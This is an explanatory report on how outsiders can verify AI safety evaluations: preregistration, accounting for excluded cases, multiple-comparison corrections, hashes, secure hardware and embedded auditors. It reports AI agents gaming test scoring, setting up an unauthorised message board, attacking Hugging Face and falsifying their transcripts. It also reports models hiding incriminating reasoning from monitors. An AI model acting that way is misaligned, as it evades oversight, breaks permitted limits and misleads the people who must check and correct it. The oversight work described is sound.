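A larger comparison between selected results and later ones comes from finance. *All that glitters is not gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) examined 888 trading algorithms that people had built and backtested on Quantopian, an online platform. It compared each algorithm's backtest with its performance on at least six months of later market data. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest, a standard measure of return relative to risk, explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance.

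That alone doesn't prove overfitting, because six months of returns are noisy and would be hard to predict from any backtest. Wiecki and colleagues also found that the more backtesting someone had done on an algorithm, the further its later performance fell short of the backtest. Selection would produce this pattern, but people may also spend more time adjusting algorithms that were weak to begin with. Investors usually can't check this themselves because, according to *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014), most analysts rarely report how many configurations they tried.

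Medicine has the best evidence on changes of measure, because researchers have to register clinical trials and name a primary outcome, the main result by which they will judge the treatment. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) compared 389 published trials with their registrations. In 130 of them (33%), at least one primary outcome had changed. The most common change was omitting or no longer identifying a registered outcome (66 trials), followed by adding a new one (40) and measuring at a different time (17).

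Trials with a changed outcome reported effects that were 16% larger on average, with a 95% interval from 4% to 27%. For example, if a typical trial without a change found that a drug cut the odds of a bad outcome by 20%, a similar trial with a change would report a cut of about 33%. This doesn't prove that switching outcomes caused the difference, because the two groups of trials also differed in funding and design. Adjusting for these differences raised the estimate to 19%. But when Chen and colleagues left out trials with more than two treatment groups, the estimate fell to 4%, which could easily be due to chance.

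More is known about how often studies change their outcomes than about the effect of those changes. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combined 70 articles covering more than 6,000 studies, nearly all of them medical, and estimated that 29% to 37% of studies have a discrepancy in a primary outcome. Some of these changes will have been sensible and openly explained, but most of the articles didn't record whether the researchers had disclosed them. *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials* found that 104 of 212 trials switched a primary outcome and only 16 justified the change.

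### Enriched samples

Choosing cases that are likely to contain problems is often good practice. When a team says it has done this, it is called declared enrichment. Hidden selection can use the same cases, but the team doesn't tell readers how it chose them.

OpenAI's audit of user sentiment is an example of enrichment. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how reasoning models searched past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood had worsened, then considered whether ChatGPT's actions had caused it. In one case, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete some data, and the macro deleted entire rows. The request was ambiguous, so the mistake became clear only when the user complained.

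Conversations with worsening sentiment were about twice as likely to violate the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Reading them is therefore an efficient way to find problems, but their violation rate overstates the rate in ordinary use. Sheahan doesn't give the underlying rates, so the numbers in the following example are invented.

| Type of conversation | Share of traffic | Number reviewed | Violations found | Rate |
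|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worsening sentiment | 5% | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| All others | 95% | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |

The team found 30 violations in 2,000 conversations, or 1.5%. This overstates the rate in real traffic because half the sample came from a group that makes up only 5% of that traffic. The team corrects this by weighting each group's rate by its share of traffic, which gives 0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.05%.

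The enriched sample finds more violations, but the reweighted estimate of their rate is less precise, with a standard error of 0.30 percentage points compared with 0.23 for a random sample of 2,000 conversations. In this example, about 90% of all violations occur in conversations without worsening sentiment, so a team that read only the conversations where sentiment worsened would miss most violations.

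Reweighting requires the team to know each group's share of traffic and to review some conversations from every group. It doesn't work for the second data set Sheahan describes, which combines real conversations with attacks written by human testers. Those attacks have no share of ordinary traffic, so no set of weights would turn the results into a real-world rate. Sheahan states that this set contains more problems than real traffic and uses it to compare graders, which is reasonable.

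A grader whose flags are nearly all correct on data enriched with violations can still produce mostly false alarms in ordinary traffic, where violations are much rarer.

### Comparing the report with its registration

If the developer registered a plan, readers can check the report against it as follows:

1. Find the original version of the registration and any later amendments, with their dates.
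2. List every choice it fixed, including the time window, exclusions, categories, grader, threshold, baseline and stopping point.
3. Mark each one as kept, changed or missing from the report.
4. Look for results in the report that the plan doesn't mention.
5. For each difference, find out when the team made the change and which results it had already seen.

A change to a registered plan can be legitimate. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) registered a test of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, then realised the test questions didn't measure it. He added a proper sycophancy test in a dated addendum and kept the original questions as a non-safety comparison. Readers can judge that decision because both sets of results are available.

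*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of AI essay graders, lists in an appendix every departure from the plan that affected an analysis or a claim. One entry records a hypothesis that failed as registered. Another records that a provider restricted access to one of the graders partway through, so the researchers reported the affected analysis with and without that grader. They also disclose that they had seen descriptive results from a pilot of 30 essays before they amended the plan.

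This check depends on a specific plan that was recorded early. In the sample from which Chen and colleagues drew their 389 trials, another 74 had no clear primary outcome in the registry and 92 were registered only after the study was complete. Journal rules don't always prevent late registration. Five psychiatry journals required researchers to register trials before starting them, but *Is Mandatory Prospective Trial Registration Working to Prevent Publication of Unregistered Trials* found that 61 of the 160 registered trials in those journals were registered late, about half of them by a year or more.

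Registration after private trials is harder to detect. A company could replay the same conversations under ten set-ups, register the one that gave the best result, and then run it again as if for the first time. The timestamp would prove when the company filed the plan, and the report would match the plan, but neither would reveal the earlier trials.

One solution is to register a plan for models that don't exist yet. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), researchers tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models. In March 2026 they registered the data, the configurations, the exclusion rules and the criteria for including future models. They then applied the plan to six models released afterwards, so their private trials couldn't have revealed the outcomes for those six. An AI company could do the same for its next model, but it would still control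 which checkpoint to release and when, so its plan would need to cover those choices too.

### Accounting for every case

The next check is to trace the cases from the eligible pool to the final sample. Each exclusion needs a case count and a reason, and the excluded cases and the final sample must add up to the eligible pool. Chen and colleagues give a good example of this.

| Step | Removed | Remaining |
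|---|---|---|
| Articles drawn at random from the search results | – | 1,488 |
| Irrelevant title or abstract | 864 | 624 |
| Unsuitable after reading the full text | 65 | 559 |
| Trial not registered | 4 | 555 |
| Trial registered after completion | 92 | 463 |
| No clear primary outcome in the registry | 74 | 389 |
| No primary outcome in the publication | 22 | 367 |
| Effect impossible to recalculate | 29 | 338 |

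The table shows which way the exclusions might bias the result. The study left out 170 trials with missing, late or unclear registrations. These may be the trials whose researchers felt most free to change their outcomes, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may therefore have underestimated the consequences.

Readers can also calculate how much the excluded cases could change a reported failure rate. Suppose a developer starts with 1,000 agent runs, excludes 100 that crashed, finds 9 failures in the remaining 900, and reports a failure rate of 1%. If none of the excluded runs would have failed, the rate across all 1,000 runs is 0.9%, but if all of them would have, it is 10.9%. The true rate is probably near the lower end, but the developer should read a random sample of the crashed runs before assuming so.

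The numbers can add up even if the pool was chosen selectively. A company that defines the pool as "incidents reviewed by the safety team" leaves out any incidents that nobody sent to that team.

### Listing every run

A list of runs covers every time the team tested a model or safeguard on the data, including tests it abandoned. For each run, it should give the date, model version, grader version, number of cases and result. Ideally the testing software creates the list, because people forget failed runs or decide they were only practice.

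Without a list of attempts, readers can still estimate the largest number of hidden attempts at which a result would remain significant, which is roughly 0.05 divided by the p-value. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) examines the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly released models. The top model led its comparator by 2.61 standard errors, which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.0045. That lead remains significant if the developer privately tested up to 11 variants, but not if it tested 27, as Meta did on the other leaderboard. In the second version, one lead of 3.01 standard errors would remain significant with up to 38 variants.

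The crude answer is often too strict, because variants of one model tend to make the same mistakes and so offer fewer chances for a lucky score. Yang and Chen calculate that the top model's lead could hold up after 13 to 17 attempts if the variants' scores are moderately correlated (0.42 to 0.56), and after 27 if every pair of variants has a correlation of at least 0.69. But outsiders can't measure these correlations for variants they have never seen. When Yang and Chen also allowed for selection in the other quantities they estimated, the number of attempts for a correlation of 0.56 fell to eight.

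They also examined 394 cases on the first leaderboard where one developer's model ranked just above another's. In 391 of them, the difference wasn't statistically significant, even assuming the developer had tested only one variant. Readers should therefore check the ordinary error bars before worrying about hidden attempts.

A complete list of runs can't capture everything the team learned. An engineer may have tried a similar test at a previous company or heard which settings worked for a colleague. Yang and Chen point out that a declared number of variants isn't enough either, because it doesn't show whether the developer built later variants in response to earlier scores. Their calculation doesn't cover variants built that way.

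### Recomputing under other reasonable choices

If the data are available, readers or the developer can repeat the analysis with different choices and see whether the conclusion holds. They list the reasonable alternatives for each decision, run every workable combination, and publish all the results. Researchers call this a specification curve.

Gringras studied how safety scores change when a model works inside a scaffold, the software that breaks up tasks and passes them to the model. He planned to compare the results under different combinations of analysis choices, and listed 29 choices open to him. In the main analysis he varied which tests to include, which models to include and how to treat answers that the software couldn't read, which gave 18 combinations. In a wider analysis he varied nine choices, which gave 384.

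He also found that identifying refusals by keyword search, instead of using a language model as the grader, would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of his five exploratory findings. The 18 main combinations couldn't have revealed this because they didn't vary the scoring rule. A specification curve shows only the effects of the choices its author includes, and the author can leave out one that matters.

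The combinations also share most of their data, so agreement among 350 of 384 is weaker evidence than agreement among 350 separate studies. If the grader has the same fault throughout, every combination will contain it. Some alternatives may be plainly worse than the original choice, and a developer shouldn't have to give a crude keyword search the same weight as a grader that people have checked. Showing which choices change the answer and explaining the preferred one is more useful than counting how many combinations agree.

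### Correcting for the number of comparisons

A report that covers 20 categories has 20 chances to find a significant improvement by luck. The simplest correction, called Bonferroni, divides the 5% error rate by the number of comparisons, so each category needs a p-value below 0.0025. Holm's method is slightly less strict and gives the same protection:

1. Put the p-values in order, smallest first.
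2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on.
3. Stop at the first one that is too large, and treat it and all the later ones as unproven.

If the three smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004 and 0.03, the first passes because it is below 0.0025. The second fails because it is above 0.0026, so the developer can claim an improvement in one category instead of three.

For safety, the correction for multiple comparisons should apply more to claims of improvement than to warnings. Suppose a company tests 20 categories and finds that a harmful behaviour has increased in one of them, with a p-value of 0.01. If it dismisses the increase because it tested so many categories, it may release a model with a real problem. A sensible response is to collect more data on that category.

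The correction also has to include comparisons that the report leaves out. If the company tested 60 categories and published 20, dividing the significance threshold by 20 instead of 60 is too lenient. Even with the correct count, the size of the winning result is still exaggerated, so it has to be measured again on fresh data.

None of these checks works well for choices that leave no record. Gringras describes preregistration as "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation, and the infrastructure for it is still incomplete. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a project that organises published AI test results, plans to link them to a preregistration system once someone has implemented one. For now, its collection lacks any result that nobody publishes or contributes. The same problem arises inside a company that deletes its agent logs after 30 days. An incident someone notices on day 40 can't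 enter any eligible pool, and the case count will still add up without it.

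## What outsiders can check, and with what access

People outside a company usually can't tell whether a case or a test run is missing, because only the company has the complete record. How much they can check depends on what the company shares, which can range from the published report alone to the full logs and the software that produced the results.

### Reading the report and asking questions

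Anyone with the published text can redo its arithmetic and compare the text with the registration and earlier system cards. They can't find a mislabelled response or an unreported run this way. A reader who can also ask the company questions can learn much more.

Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, reviewed an OpenAI safety analysis. OpenAI had found that during part of the training of several recent models, the graders that set the rewards could see the models' chains of thought. A model that loses reward for what it writes in its reasoning may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts, which makes it harder to monitor. OpenAI looked back at the affected training and concluded that it had probably done little damage.

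Redwood saw an early draft and discussed it in detail with OpenAI's staff, but had to take the company's word for several claims. OpenAI argued that graders with and without access to the reasoning gave similar verdicts, agreeing about as often as two graders without access whose instructions differed slightly. Redwood pointed out that two such graders might disagree in 3% of cases anyway, so the comparison couldn't rule out a 1% effect from seeing the reasoning.

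Even a 1% effect could matter if there was enough training. Redwood guessed that the whole run might have used ten trillion tokens. If 1.5% of them were affected, and seeing the reasoning changed 1% of the verdicts on those tokens, the changed verdicts could have covered 10¹³ × 0.015 × 0.01 = 1.5 billion tokens. That might exceed the training in almost all published experiments on how quickly such pressure makes a model's reasoning unreliable.

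OpenAI withheld the actual amount of training as commercially sensitive, and Redwood called this the most important fact missing from the analysis. OpenAI did disclose that all but one of its experiments applied this pressure to more samples than the training of any released model did. Redwood found that convincing for the properties OpenAI had measured, but was less sure about rarer ones, such as whether a model occasionally mentions a misaligned goal.

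Redwood judged that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models, but said this depended on how much one trusted OpenAI. Redwood found the analysis very reasonable if one assumed the best about whatever OpenAI hadn't shown, somewhat worse if one ignored claims without evidence, and "absolutely not convincing" if one assumed the worst. This breakdown is more useful than a simple endorsement because readers can apply their own level of trust. The review also improved the analysis, since OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions.

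### Replaying public conversations

Outsiders can replay public conversations, though not a company's private ones. Williams and colleagues tested this with WildChat, a collection of a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024. Users got free access in return for letting their anonymised chats be published. The team had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each replace the last answer in 100,000 randomly chosen conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real ChatGPT traffic.

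The mean error factor with WildChat was 2.44, against 1.75 for replays of OpenAI's own recent conversations. Using WildChat to choose the better of two models gave the right answer 63.9% of the time, which is significantly better than chance but still wrong in more than a third of cases.

In a companion post, Sheahan and Carroll added two older models, o3 and GPT-5. They report that 95% of the forecasts were within about a factor of 11 of the real rate, so individual forecasts can be far worse than the average suggests. Replaying WildChat conversations reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one. This is encouraging because the conversations long predate that model, so the replay must have picked up something about the model itself.

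WildChat was much worse for the six categories most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tools or misreporting finished work. Sheahan and Carroll report errors there about 37 times as large as in the other categories. That seems inconsistent with the mean error factor of 3.6 they give for a group of eight categories that includes these six. An error factor can't be below 1, so a ratio of 37 would mean the six averaged at least 37. The 37 probably comes from a different kind of average, which a few extreme misses can dominate. Errors in the agent categories were also significantly larger in a separate test using the likelihood score, so WildChat does seem to be worse for them, though the size of the difference is doubtful.

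WildChat contains few conversations of this kind. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting. The comparison also took the real rates from ChatGPT traffic, so it can't show how well WildChat would predict the behaviour of coding agents.

Outside researchers also usually can't see a model's raw chain of thought. OpenAI's graders use it to judge the misalignment categories, so both publications tested grading without it.

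| Publication | Models | Mean error factor with reasoning | Mean error factor without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Sheahan and Carroll | The same three, plus o3 and GPT-5 | 3.6 | 4.0 |

The figures differ because the post covers more models. A footnote in the post says its numbers "may vary slightly" from the paper's, but a rise from 2.5 to 3.6 isn't slight. If these are simple averages over models, the two added models must have had error factors of about 5, with or without the reasoning. WildChat may therefore work much worse for some models than for others.

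The paper found no statistically significant difference between grading with and without the reasoning, but with so few categories, the test could easily have missed a real difference. The effect on error also varied between categories. For concealed uncertainty, where the model hides its doubts from the user, the error roughly tripled without the reasoning. That makes sense, since a grader who sees only a confident answer can't tell that the model had doubts.

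Only OpenAI could have measured these errors, because only it has the real rates. Outsiders can rerun the WildChat half of the comparison but can't check the other half. They also can't assume the same error factors apply to another company's models. WildChat came from ChatGPT users, and Williams and colleagues say it may predict OpenAI's models especially well. They encourage other developers to run the same comparison on their own traffic.

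The error factors may not hold for outsiders testing OpenAI's models either. Sheahan and Carroll ran the WildChat replays with the same safety systems as the product, which a researcher using the public API may not be able to do. WildChat is also getting older, and any developer can train on it. If outside audits based on WildChat became important, developers would have a reason to make their models behave especially well on it, and the replays would underestimate misbehaviour elsewhere.

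### Why did WildChat agree with Petri?

Sheahan and Carroll also compared WildChat with Petri, an Anthropic tool that instead generates artificial conversations over several turns to provoke serious misbehaviour, such as deception or attempts to undermine oversight. Fifteen models from four companies answered 10,000 WildChat prompts, and GPT-5.4 flagged any answer it classified as misaligned. Eleven of these models also appeared in a published chart of Petri scores.

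The WildChat and Petri methods ranked the eleven models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.973 (1 is perfect agreement) and the same order for 53 of the 55 pairs. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and don't know which is right. WildChat may measure a general tendency to behave well that also holds when the stakes are high. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may depend largely on ordinary faults, such as making things up or complying too readily, in which case the agreement is weak evidence about rare and serious misbehaviour. Comparing WildChat's ranking with Petri's results on only the most serious behaviours would help decide between these explanations.

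Release dates could explain some of the agreement too. Sheahan and Carroll found similar trends over time in both sets of scores. If newer models generally do better on both tests, the tests will rank old and new models in much the same order even if they measure different things. Comparing models released within a few months of each other would be more informative, but eleven models allow few such comparisons.

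Replacing the judge with o3 hardly changed the WildChat ranking of the 15 models. The ranking is therefore less likely to result from a quirk of one judge, but both judges came from OpenAI and could share a bias toward its models. A judge from another company would be a better check.

### Testing the model itself

Outsiders with access to a model can run tests that the developer hasn't seen. The UK's AI Security Institute did this with GPT-6 Astra and found that the model's perfect record on OpenAI's honeypot did not carry over to a different scenario.

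METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had unusually good access to GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought, a set-up guide, and answers to a questionnaire about risk. But METR disclosed at the top of its post that it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. Readers therefore know that OpenAI could have stopped METR from publishing something, but not whether it did.

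Access to a model doesn't ensure that an outsider's test results will hold in real use. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure results hold outside the settings evaluators test. An outsider who has the model but no recent ChatGPT conversations can't check a forecast of how often it will misbehave in ChatGPT. They also can't find out how many other tests the company ran or whether it tested the version it later released.

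### Reading the transcripts of an incident

OpenAI let three outsiders examine its records after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is Redwood's chief scientist. They took no payment from OpenAI, but it gave them free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, worth roughly $400,000, to analyse the data.

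The investigators saw about 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had set up without permission, and about 1,300 agent transcripts with the raw chain of thought. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could ask for more data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model, an unreleased research model. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and it removed some details of how that model was trained and used. The investigators state that, apart from redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

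The investigators' access improved as the investigation went on. OpenAI chose the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, which would tend to leave out agents that used the board without attacking anyone. Before the third visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for agents that had used the board. It then supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. They say the later visits led them to expand and revise their report substantially.

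They also tested whether the transcripts were complete by drawing 100 random messages from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. With a sample of 100, 95% confidence in a figure above 95% allows at most one untraced message. This is a good way to check a company's choice of cases, because the board and the transcripts recorded the same events separately. But OpenAI supplied both, so the check relies on the board data being complete.

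Wijk and colleagues concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the test's scoring worked so that they could cheat. Many had impossible tasks, which pushed them to look for ways around the rules.

Even with this access, the evidence had two weaknesses. Agents had falsified small parts of at least 7% of the transcripts, and the investigators couldn't rule out subtler changes they had missed. The investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. The model made errors they didn't notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. Copies of it had taken part in the attack, and the investigators acknowledge that it might have misled them on purpose.

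The agreed scope also limited the conclusions. The investigation covered seven questions, including one OpenAI had requested about whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. It didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether there had been similar incidents, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes would work, so it provides no evidence for OpenAI's claim that the safeguards in its products would have prevented the attack.

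According to The Decoder, METR said a fuller investigation would need to examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned countermeasures would address its causes. METR expects this to take weeks or months.

### What a hash can prove

Some technical tools let outsiders check part of an evaluation without seeing all of it. The simplest is a cryptographic hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single character in the file produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code.

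A developer can use a hash to commit to a forecast without revealing it. Before release, it posts the hash of the forecast file somewhere that records a date the developer can't alter. After release, it publishes the file, and anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that the forecast hasn't changed. The same method works for test data, grader instructions and model weights.

Short files need extra protection. If the file contains only one rate between 0 and 100, to one decimal place, there are 1,001 possibilities, and an outsider could hash them all to find the match. To prevent this, the developer can add a long random string to the file before hashing it, then reveal the string along with the forecast.

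If a dataset contains real conversations, a user may later ask the company to delete one. With a single hash for the whole dataset, that deletion would make the check fail. The company can instead hash each conversation separately, with its own random string, and then publish a hash of the full list of hashes. If it deletes a conversation, it keeps that conversation's hash in the list so that outsiders can still verify the rest.

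A hash proves only that the data are unchanged, not that the company chose them fairly. A company could replay 50 sets of conversations and publish the hash of the one on which its model did best. It could also publish hashes of many forecasts and reveal only the best one. If a forecast says whether each of five categories will rise or fall, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible forecasts, and a company that hashes all of them is certain to have one that is right. Outsiders need to know how many hashes the company published, and the company has to commit to revealing the data or forecast behind each one.

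A random draw can stop a company from picking convenient conversations for its sample. The company first publishes a hash of the complete list of eligible conversations. It then selects the sample using a rule it has already announced and a public random number generated after the hash was published, such as a national lottery result. The company could still leave conversations off the list, and only someone with access to the original logs could discover that.

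### Outside test sets and secure hardware

An outside body can hold the test data, as NIST does in the programme described earlier, but readers must then place some of their trust in that body. It could drop a question after seeing the scores, or write questions that don't resemble real use. Publishing a hash of the test before testing the first model would at least expose any later change.

The developer still has to run the hidden prompts on its model without seeing them, and the evaluator has to test the model without getting a copy of it. Secure hardware can satisfy both. A typical procedure is as follows:

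1. The developer and the evaluator inspect the program that will run the test and agree on its hash.
2. A special processor loads the program into encrypted memory that even the machine's owner can't read. It then signs a statement containing the program's hash.
3. Both sides check the statement. The developer sends the encrypted model and the evaluator sends the encrypted prompts.
4. The program runs the test and releases only the results that both sides agreed to share.

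According to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the researchers behind Google's encrypted pilot expect this protection to matter most for cybersecurity tests and evaluations by government bodies. In both cases, the test material may be dangerous or secret.

Secure hardware doesn't make a test realistic, and the model may still recognise that it is being evaluated. If the program releases only scores, the evaluator can't read the answers to check whether a surprising result came from the model or from a faulty grader. The evaluator also needs proof that the tested model is the one customers use. A hash of the weights can provide this only if the company also lets someone check the hash of the model running in its product.

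### Evaluators inside the companies

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month at the White House, the leaders of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord that included working with an outside auditor or evaluator.

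The companies and the evaluators then disagreed about publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that, as late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by evaluators it hadn't worked with. OpenAI said it was asking only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports.

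Anthropic's first choice of evaluator, Accenture, also raised doubts about independence. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group and that Anthropic would pay for the evaluation. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

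The arrangement with METR looks much stronger. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic announced on October 15 that six METR employees had started work in its offices, with roughly the same internal tools as its own risk-assessment staff. Anthropic can't veto their findings and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can say publicly if it thinks the redactions are excessive.

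The METR team can't see customer data, communications with lawyers or, in general, the design of the models. Excluding customer data is easy to justify on privacy grounds, but if that data includes customers' conversations, METR can't read a sample of real traffic to check whether a grader labelled it correctly.

On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each gets the access OpenAI considers necessary for its assessment, which can include training data, source code and monitoring systems. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. That seems right, because an evaluator who must justify each request is less likely to come across a problem nobody thought to look for.

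Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. One claim it will assess is that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert the company's controls during internal use, which requires reviewing past records. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

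Apollo's terms also limit what it can report about unrecorded choices. It can't publish something it learned only by talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that the team had tried ten versions of a replay and deleted nine, Apollo couldn't report this without surviving records or OpenAI's confirmation. It could still say that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions.

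Such conversations also depend on employees feeling free to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, including Tomek Korbak, a co-author of the deployment-simulation paper, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Outsiders can't tell who is right. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and if so, their fear would weaken an embedded evaluation whatever the reason for the dismissals.

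### The Illinois audit law

These arrangements are voluntary, but Illinois will require outside audits. Its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described it that month as the only AI law in the United States that requires third-party audits. A draft federal bill would also have the government license the auditors.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each company must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies. The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of such models. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear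 whether a business partnership like Accenture's with Anthropic would count.

The auditor must get all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company may restrict note-taking and copying or require the auditor to work on its premises. The auditor's report must cover:

- whether the company substantially complied with the law, and any material deviations;
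- the company's internal controls;
- the audit's methods and the kinds of information reviewed;
- the people involved and any conflicts of interest.

The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It must explain the nature of any redactions as far as confidentiality allows.

The law requires an audit of compliance, which doesn't establish that a company's evaluations are sound. Each company writes the safety framework it must follow, so an auditor could find full compliance even if the framework allows a replay with a poor tool simulator. But the audit also covers the law's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor could object if a company presented a replay as stronger evidence than it was, unless the company made the statement reasonably and in good faith.

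The Act defines catastrophic risk as a danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Forecasts of calculator hacking or hateful answers would normally fall outside this definition, so an Illinois auditor would probably never review most of the published replay results.

### Matching access to faults

The table assumes that the outsider has the time and skill to use the access.

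| Access | Faults it can reveal | Faults that can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Published text | Arithmetic errors, missing counts, departures from a registered plan | Wrong labels, unreported runs |
| Text and answers from staff | Unsupported steps in the argument, gaps in the evidence | False or incomplete answers |
| Public substitute data | Large differences between models in ordinary chat | Failures in agent work, and the substitute's own error for companies that haven't validated it |
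| Published hashes | Changes to a forecast, dataset or grader after the hash was published | Earlier trials, unfair selection |
| Test set held by a third party | Overfitting to public tests, selective reporting of scores on that test | Failures that the test doesn't cover |
| Secure hardware | Differences between public scores and scores on prompts the developer can't see | Unrealistic tests, or a different model in the product |
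| Model access | Failure to reproduce a result, good behaviour limited to familiar tests | Real-world rates, unpublished tests |
| Transcripts | Wrong labels, misread motives, a misleading account of an incident | Cases missing from the supplied records, causes in training |
| Full logs and pipeline | Missing cases, abandoned runs, tuning to the test data, differences between a replay and the product | Deleted records, choices nobody wrote down, anything outside the agreed scope |

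## What a report should state

Outsiders can check only a few of these things unless the developer's report provides the necessary details. Most of these details are easy to supply. A developer can state a sample size or the reason for an exclusion in one sentence, but readers can rarely work it out themselves. Several standards already list what such a report should contain, though they were written for other kinds of evaluation.

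### What existing standards require

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes the most detailed standard for AI safety reports. Its 28 criteria apply to reports on tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Each criterion has a minimum for partial credit and further requirements for full credit. For example, a report earns partial credit if it states whether a test can give strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability. For full credit, it must also give the score ranges that would count as strong evidence, justify them, and state whether the company chose them before or after running the test.

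Under STREAM, a report gets credit only for information it contains. This rule is strict but sensible, because few readers will piece together an account like OpenAI's of its GPT-5.4 forecasts, which is spread across a registry, a system card, a paper's appendix and a blog post. STREAM assesses only the reporting, so, as McCaslin and colleagues point out, a report can meet the standard even if the evaluation is badly flawed, provided readers can see the flaws.

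NIST AI 800-2, draft guidance released in January 2026, covers automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions that a program runs and scores. It explains how to choose a benchmark, run it, and analyse and report the results. NIST AI 800-3, which deals with uncertainty, uses results from 22 language models on three benchmarks to show that a more elaborate statistical model often gives more precise error estimates than the usual methods.

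The table compares these with two 2025 documents for AI companies, the California law SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models. It also compares them with TRIPOD+AI (2024), a checklist for studies of medical prediction models, such as those that estimate a patient's risk of a stroke.

| Document | Status | Data | Conditions | Uncertainty | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
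| STREAM | Voluntary | Number and type of test items, with an example | Model version, active safeguards, prompting methods | Error measures and number of runs | Outside confirmation of sensitive details left out |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Voluntary | Benchmarks that suit a stated objective | How to set up and run the test | Analysis of results | Written for developers and outside evaluators |
| EU Code of Practice, model report | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Random samples of inputs and outputs | How the company tested the model | Uncertainties and assumptions about use | Outside evaluation, with exceptions |
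| SB 53 | Law | No detailed requirement | No detailed requirement | No detailed requirement | How far outside evaluators were involved |
| TRIPOD+AI | Voluntary | Sources, dates, eligibility and number of patients at each stage | Differences between development and test settings | Confidence intervals | Funding, conflicts of interest, registration, access to data and code |

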